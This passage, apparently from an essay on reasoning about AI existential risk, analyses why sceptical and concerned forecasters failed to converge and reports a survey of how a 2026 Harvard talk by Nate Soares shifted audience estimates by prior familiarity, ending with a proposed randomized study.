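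Distrust of long arguments is generally sound, since any step can fail. It would be absurdity bias if the sceptics distrusted long arguments only when the conclusions sounded silly. Nobody has tested whether they do, although Rosenberg and colleagues would like to know whether the same people distrust theoretical arguments in other debates, and whether such people forecast better.

The rule of distrusting long arguments also favours the sceptics less clearly than it seems to. A concerned participant, called Teshi in the report, pointed out that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, while the concerned multiply those of the steps needed for survival. Six steps with a 50% chance each give a 1.6% chance of extinction under the first approach, but a 1.6% chance of survival under the second. Forecasters still have to decide which outcome happens by default when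 a step fails, and the rule doesn't settle that.

How heavily a sceptic discounts the concerned group's reasoning also matters. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 20%, the concerned group's final median, if that reasoning is sound, and at zero if it isn't. An overall estimate of 0.12% then implies a 0.6% chance that the reasoning is sound, which is severe but defensible for someone who has seen many such theories fail. The lowest final estimate among the sceptics, one in a million, would imply a chance of 1 in 200,000. A general distrust of theory can't justify that much confidence, particularly after eight weeks with intelligent people who still found the theory convincing. A concerned participant who says 20% can be much less sure that the sceptics are wrong, and could give them an even chance of being right while putting the risk at 40% if they aren't.

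The forecasters' failure to converge doesn't prove that anyone was irrational, or show which side is biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann, according to which rational people with the same priors must agree once their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. But the sceptical and concerned forecasters had different priors, since they began with different views of how the world works, and they didn't trust each other's reasoning. Under those conditions, two careful people can talk for a long time without either changing their estimate.

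### An audience that did move

A shorter event had a larger effect. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

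The survey used the AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, which exaggerates the change, since the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and 54 of the 89 chose the same range twice. Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

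| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers do not appear to have been dismissing the danger as absurd before the event. The audience's median estimate was already around 50%, and familiarity had no significant relation to people's estimates. Afterwards, people who knew less gave higher estimates than people who knew more, so the event moved newcomers away from the self-described experts in the room. There were only ten of these experts, which is too few to say much about experts in general.

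Kestin and Soares note that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs. A persuasive talk would raise both estimates and confidence even if its conclusion were false. Explaining how an outcome could happen makes it seem more likely, as it did for the baseball fans who explained a win by the Montreal Expos, and this audience had just heard someone explain how humans could go extinct. Some may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening for an hour, even though the survey was anonymous. A good speaker on the other side might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates and left them just as confident.

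To find out whether discussion removes a bias, researchers would have to measure the bias as well as participants' estimates of the risk. They could first ask participants which premises they reject and why, then randomly assign them to a talk arguing that AI is dangerous, a talk arguing that it isn't, or a talk that only corrects fictional tropes, such as the idea that a machine must be conscious to pursue a goal. If the talk on tropes raised estimates only among participants who had relied on a trope it corrected, and the rise lasted a month, that trope had probably been holding their estimates down.
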